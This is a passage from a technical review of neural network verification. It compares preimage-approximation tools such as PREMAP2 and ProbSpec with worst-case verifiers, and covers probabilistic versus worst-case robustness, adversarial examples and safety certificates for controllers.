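| Larger | Women | 0.511 ± 0.015 | 0.532 ± 0.029 | 0.464 | 0.554 |
| Larger | Men | 0.669 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.013 | 0.633 | 0.708 |

On the smaller network, PREMAP2 split both neurons and found the exact preimage, so its limits coincide. Yet both of its average estimates are above ProbSpec's proved upper limits. If the two tools used the same input distribution, PREMAP2's averages are too high by at least 0.010 for women and 0.007 for men, and all of this error comes from sampling. For men, the effective sample size was 6.9% of the actual size, or about 690 points if the tool started with its usual 10,000. An estimate from that many points has a standard error of about 0.018, close to the variation between seeds. ProbSpec's boxes don't fit the preimage exactly, but its limits are proved and don't vary between runs.

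On the larger network, PREMAP2 finished in about 35 seconds, while ProbSpec timed out after ten minutes with much wider limits. Björklund and colleagues conclude from PREMAP2's results that this network always violates the fairness threshold, which they describe as a difference of 0.15 between the groups. But PREMAP2's limits allow a difference anywhere from 0.669 − 0.532 = 0.137 to 0.174, a range that includes the threshold. PREMAP2's result is therefore inconclusive, as is ProbSpec's.

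Fairness rules often use a ratio instead. Boetius and colleagues mention a common requirement that the disadvantaged group's rate be at least 0.8 times the other group's. On PREMAP2's average figures, the larger network's ratio is between 0.746 and 0.795, so it would narrowly fail, but the variation between seeds is far larger than that margin. ProbSpec's limits put the ratio between 0.655 and 0.875, which doesn't settle whether the network meets the requirement. For the smaller network, they put it between 0.820 and 0.847, which proves that it meets the requirement for this input distribution.

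## When does each objective answer the question that matters?

Zhang and colleagues ran PREMAP and the worst-case verifier α,β-CROWN on the same four problems. Two concern the Cartpole controller, with different ranges for the pole's angular velocity. The other two concern an MNIST classifier, with different limits on the change to each pixel:

| Problem | α,β-CROWN | Seconds | PREMAP coverage | Polytopes | Seconds |
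|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, −1.642 to −1.546 | yes | 3.3 | 100% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cartpole, −1.642 to 0 | no | 6.9 | 94.9% | 2 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, 0.026 | yes | 3.4 | 100% | 1 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | unknown | 267.1 | 100% | 2 | 3.0 |

On the wider Cartpole range the property is false, and both outputs are correct. The "no" means that the controller takes a wrong action somewhere in the region, while the two polytopes contain states where it provably takes the right one. An engineer can use the "no" to decide whether to accept the whole region, and the polytopes to find a smaller region to operate in. Neither output gives the failure rate, because the polytopes cover 94.9% of the preimage, not of the region. If the preimage filled only half of the region, the polytopes would cover about 47% of the region.

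The two tools were used for different tasks in the last row, although it looks like a clear win for PREMAP. α,β-CROWN was used to try to prove that the region contains no failures. PREMAP found two polytopes that seem to fill the region, up to sampling error, so both results could be right.

Four problems are enough to show that these outcomes occur, but too few to show how often. A single timeout is little evidence of how many of a verifier's "unknown" answers a preimage tool could turn into useful results.

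### An attacker needs only one failure

Volume is a poor measure of security, since an attacker can look for the failing inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to ε in either direction. Call the changes d₁, ..., d₇₈₄ and let the output constraint be

g = 97ε − (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₇₈₄)

The changes can add up to 784ε, so g can fall as low as −687ε. But random changes mostly cancel. If each is uniform between −ε and ε, their sum has a standard deviation of about 16.2ε. A failure then requires a sum six standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in a billion draws. An estimate based on 10,000 sampled points would almost certainly be that the preimage covers 100% of the region.

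An attacker can make the property fail by raising every pixel by only an eighth of the limit, because the changes then add up to 98ε. With ε = 0.04, each pixel changes by 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. A worst-case verifier would find this failure immediately, because g is linear and its minimum is at a corner of the box.

The number of standard deviations between the largest possible sum and the mean grows with the number of pixels. It would be only about 3.5 with four pixels but is 48.5 with 784, so random sampling will not come close to the worst case.

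A region's volume also grows very quickly with its width. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the change to each MNIST pixel from 0.06 to 0.07, which they note enlarges the region by tens of orders of magnitude. If no pixel reaches the end of its range, the factor is (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10⁵². A network could therefore misclassify every image in the smaller region, and its accuracy over the larger one could still round to 100% at 50 decimal places.

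In a typical image from the larger box, about 112 of the 784 pixels have changed by more than 0.06. The coverage ratio mostly describes images like these, so even a ratio of 0.75 doesn't show whether the polytopes include the original image.

### What a failure rate says about distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out how the two kinds of robustness relate. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values. If the network's decision boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy images cross it, the nearest error is at a distance of

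d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance doesn't depend on n, but a typical noisy image is σ√n away from the original.

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. With three input values, this is slightly more than the typical noise length of 0.17. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical noise length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion would only increase that distance to 0.60.

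Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the distances to errors that an attack found on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most test images, the distance was close to the prediction. The largest departures came from a network trained on adversarial examples, where the errors were farther away than predicted.

For a boundary of any shape, if a share μ below one half of the noisy images are errors, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a sphere, and three trained networks came close to the limit it sets. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a version for classifiers in which each class fills less than half of the input space. As the dimension grows, a smaller average change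 per input value is enough to move most points out of their class.

Given these results, a measurable failure rate is a warning about attacks, but a low rate does not show that the network is safe from them, because a tiny failing region right next to the original image would hardly affect the rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the geometry is probably not the whole explanation for adversarial examples.

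### When failures are random

For many systems the main danger is ordinary variation, such as sensor noise or an unusual viewing angle. In the 784-pixel example, a system that receives a million randomly perturbed images a day would fail about once every 1,000 days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. A "no" from a verifier shows only that a failure exists, so it doesn't help anyone make that judgement.

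*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument using the example of a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Developers are unlikely to train a network that never fails, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the one they have is safe enough to use. The distance to the nearest failure doesn't settle this, because it is a poor measure of how common failures are.

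In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) also consider worst-case robustness too strict when inputs come from a non-adversarial distribution. They would require robustness only with a given probability. *RoMA* (2021) makes a similar case for aerospace systems, which are more likely to face random disturbances than an attacker. Its measure counts a wrong label as a failure only if the network is sufficiently confident in it.

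Probabilistic robustness, the weaker requirement, can also be easier to achieve in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problems, a model can achieve it with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning needs. Worst-case robustness can reduce accuracy and require an arbitrarily large amount of data.

Rare failures are hard to count by ordinary sampling, so Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting. It starts with random inputs and keeps the fraction that come closest to violating the property, such as the tenth with the lowest values of g. It copies these inputs until the sample is back to its original size, then moves each copy at random without letting g rise above the current threshold. Repeating these steps lowers the threshold to zero. The failure probability is the product of the fractions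 kept, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes nine rounds of keeping one tenth.

If the method finds a violation, that input proves the property false. If the running estimate drops below a chosen floor, the method stops and returns zero, which is a statistical conclusion, not a proof.

A probability target also has to suit the application. Wang and Tsiotras set theirs at 95% in their main experiments, so a network could fail on one noisy input in 20 and still pass. That may be tolerable for sorting photographs, but not for steering an aircraft. A share of volume is a probability only if the noise model makes every input in the region equally likely.

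### Which direction of error is safe

Sometimes the user needs the set itself and not a number. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a lunar lander is descending rapidly to the left of its landing pad, and the controller should fire the main engine. PREMAP's under-approximation filled 90% of that region of states. The user can tell from the polytopes, but not from the percentage, whether the remaining states are high above the ground or just before touchdown.

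Any approximation has errors, and the safe direction depends on the use:

| Use | Set to approximate | Safe choice | Result if the approximation is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a controller act only where it is proved right | Inputs with the right action | Under-approximation | The system rejects some good inputs |
| Keep a vehicle away from a collision | States that lead to the obstacle | Over-approximation | The vehicle avoids some safe states |
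| Prove the network right on at least 90% of a region | Inputs with the right answer | Under-approximation | The proved share is too low |
| Prove the network wrong on at most 10% of a region | Inputs with a wrong answer | Over-approximation | The proved limit is too high |

The last two rows describe the same claim, since removing an over-approximation of the wrong answers from the region leaves an under-approximation of the right ones. Björklund and colleagues write that under-approximations give stronger compliance guarantees, which is true when the set contains acceptable inputs. An under-approximation of collision states would be dangerous because every state it missed would look safe.

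Kotha and colleagues use over-approximations for this second purpose. In their quadrotor problem, the aircraft starts somewhere in a small box of positions and velocities, and they want to prove it can't hit an obstacle. They enclose every state that leads to the obstacle. If the enclosure doesn't touch the starting box, the aircraft is safe. One half-space that separates the two sets would be enough to prove this, so shrinking the enclosure further would add nothing. Volume matters more when the starting position isn't known in advance, because a smaller enclosure leaves the aircraft more room to fly.

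### Detecting outliers

Some applications, such as outlier detection, need both approximations. Kotha and colleagues' outlier-detection network has normal training data that form two clusters. It has two ordinary class outputs and one outlier output, and it classifies an input as normal if either class score is at least as high as the outlier score.

Running the network classifies one input at a time. Checking whether it also accepts inputs far from both clusters requires reasoning about whole regions. We can do this with an over-approximation of the accepted inputs, because the network provably flags everything outside that set as an outlier.

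Björklund and colleagues' under-approximation also certifies normal inputs. They targeted coverage ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, so the undecided band between the two sets has about 20% of the volume of the exact preimage. These guarantees concern only the network's answers, so if the network has learned to accept strange inputs, the under-approximation will certify them as normal.

### Explaining an image classification

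Björklund and colleagues also used preimages to find which parts of an image matter to a classifier. The usual method covers part of the image and checks whether the answer changes, but the result can depend on the kind of cover, such as grey or blurred. For each position on a grid, they instead let the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch take any colours and estimated the share of possible patches that leave the answer unchanged. A low share marks an important part of the image. On a speed-limit sign, a patch near the digit 5 stood out slightly.

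The method was tested on a classifier trained on pictures made of one traffic sign and three unrelated images, each in its own quadrant. A good explanation should highlight the quadrant with the sign. In 20 test pictures, every patch that the volume measure highlighted was in the right quadrant. In about a fifth of the explanations, though, the method found no patch that could change the classifier's answer, so it had nothing to rank.

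They then used the time PREMAP2 needed to reach 90% coverage as a second measure, reasoning that approximation is harder where the network is highly nonlinear. With this measure added, the results came close to those of SHAP, the best of three dedicated explanation methods. The other two, LIME and LRP, highlighted more pixels outside the correct quadrant. The dedicated methods took at most a couple of seconds, whereas PREMAP2 was allowed up to ten minutes per patch position.

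The volume measure used by Björklund and colleagues doesn't really need PREMAP2, because estimating the volume of the preimage requires only running the network on random patches and counting the answers. The linear bounds contribute to the second measure, and they also prove that some patches are harmless. Neither measure rules out a rare patch that changes the answer, so a region that looks unimportant in the explanation may still be open to attack.

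### Training on whole failing regions

A volume-based search can also support a worst-case proof. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network V that gives each state of a controlled system a number. The states with V ≤ 0 form the certified region, and two conditions must hold at every state in it:

1. The state itself is safe.
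2. The controller's next action leads to another state with V ≤ 0.

Together they ensure that a system starting in the certified region stays there and remains safe.

An earlier method by Yang and colleagues looks for violations with a gradient-based attack, trains the network on the states it finds, and calls an exact verifier once the attack finds no more. The attack explores only small neighbourhoods, so it can miss failures elsewhere. When it does, the method runs a slow verification that fails, then returns to training.

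Clement and colleagues replace the attack with a search for whole failing regions. They sample states, label each by whether it violates either condition, and fit decision trees like those of Marzari and colleagues. Together, the boxes the trees classify as failing should cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%, with high confidence. The method draws new states from these boxes, checks each exactly, and trains the network on the real violations.

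Including some good states in the boxes only wastes samples, because the check removes them. Missing a failing region is worse, because the network then isn't trained on it. However, the method doesn't rely on the 95% figure for safety, since an exact worst-case verifier still has to prove both conditions everywhere once the method stops finding violations.

The table compares the two methods over three runs per task. "Certified share" is the share of truly safe states that the final certificate includes, and each run had a limit of 150 minutes:

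| Task | State variables | Certified share, attack | Certified share, regions | Seconds, attack | Seconds, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The clearest gains are on the robot arm and the racing car. On the other three tasks the certified shares barely differ, and on cart-pole the new method's share is slightly smaller, despite the abstract's claim of larger regions on every benchmark. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved boundaries of the failing set, which boxes fit poorly. The new method was two to five times as fast on the four tasks that both methods completed, but the attack-based times vary widely, with a standard deviation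 larger than the mean on the unicycle and the robot arm.

They also compared the region search with random sampling from the whole state space. On the pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 training steps on average, compared with 1,563 for the region search. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 steps, while the region search needed 2,129. Uniform samples probably hit too few violations once training has made the failing set small.

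Finally, they used the racing car's certificate as a safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the state the planned action would lead to, and switches to a backup controller if that state is outside the certified region. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the main controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times, but the filtered system never crashed. The simulation included steering delays and sensor disturbances, which the safety proof doesn't cover. Five runs are also too few to show that crashes are rare, since a true crash rate of up to 45% is consistent with that result at 95% confidence.
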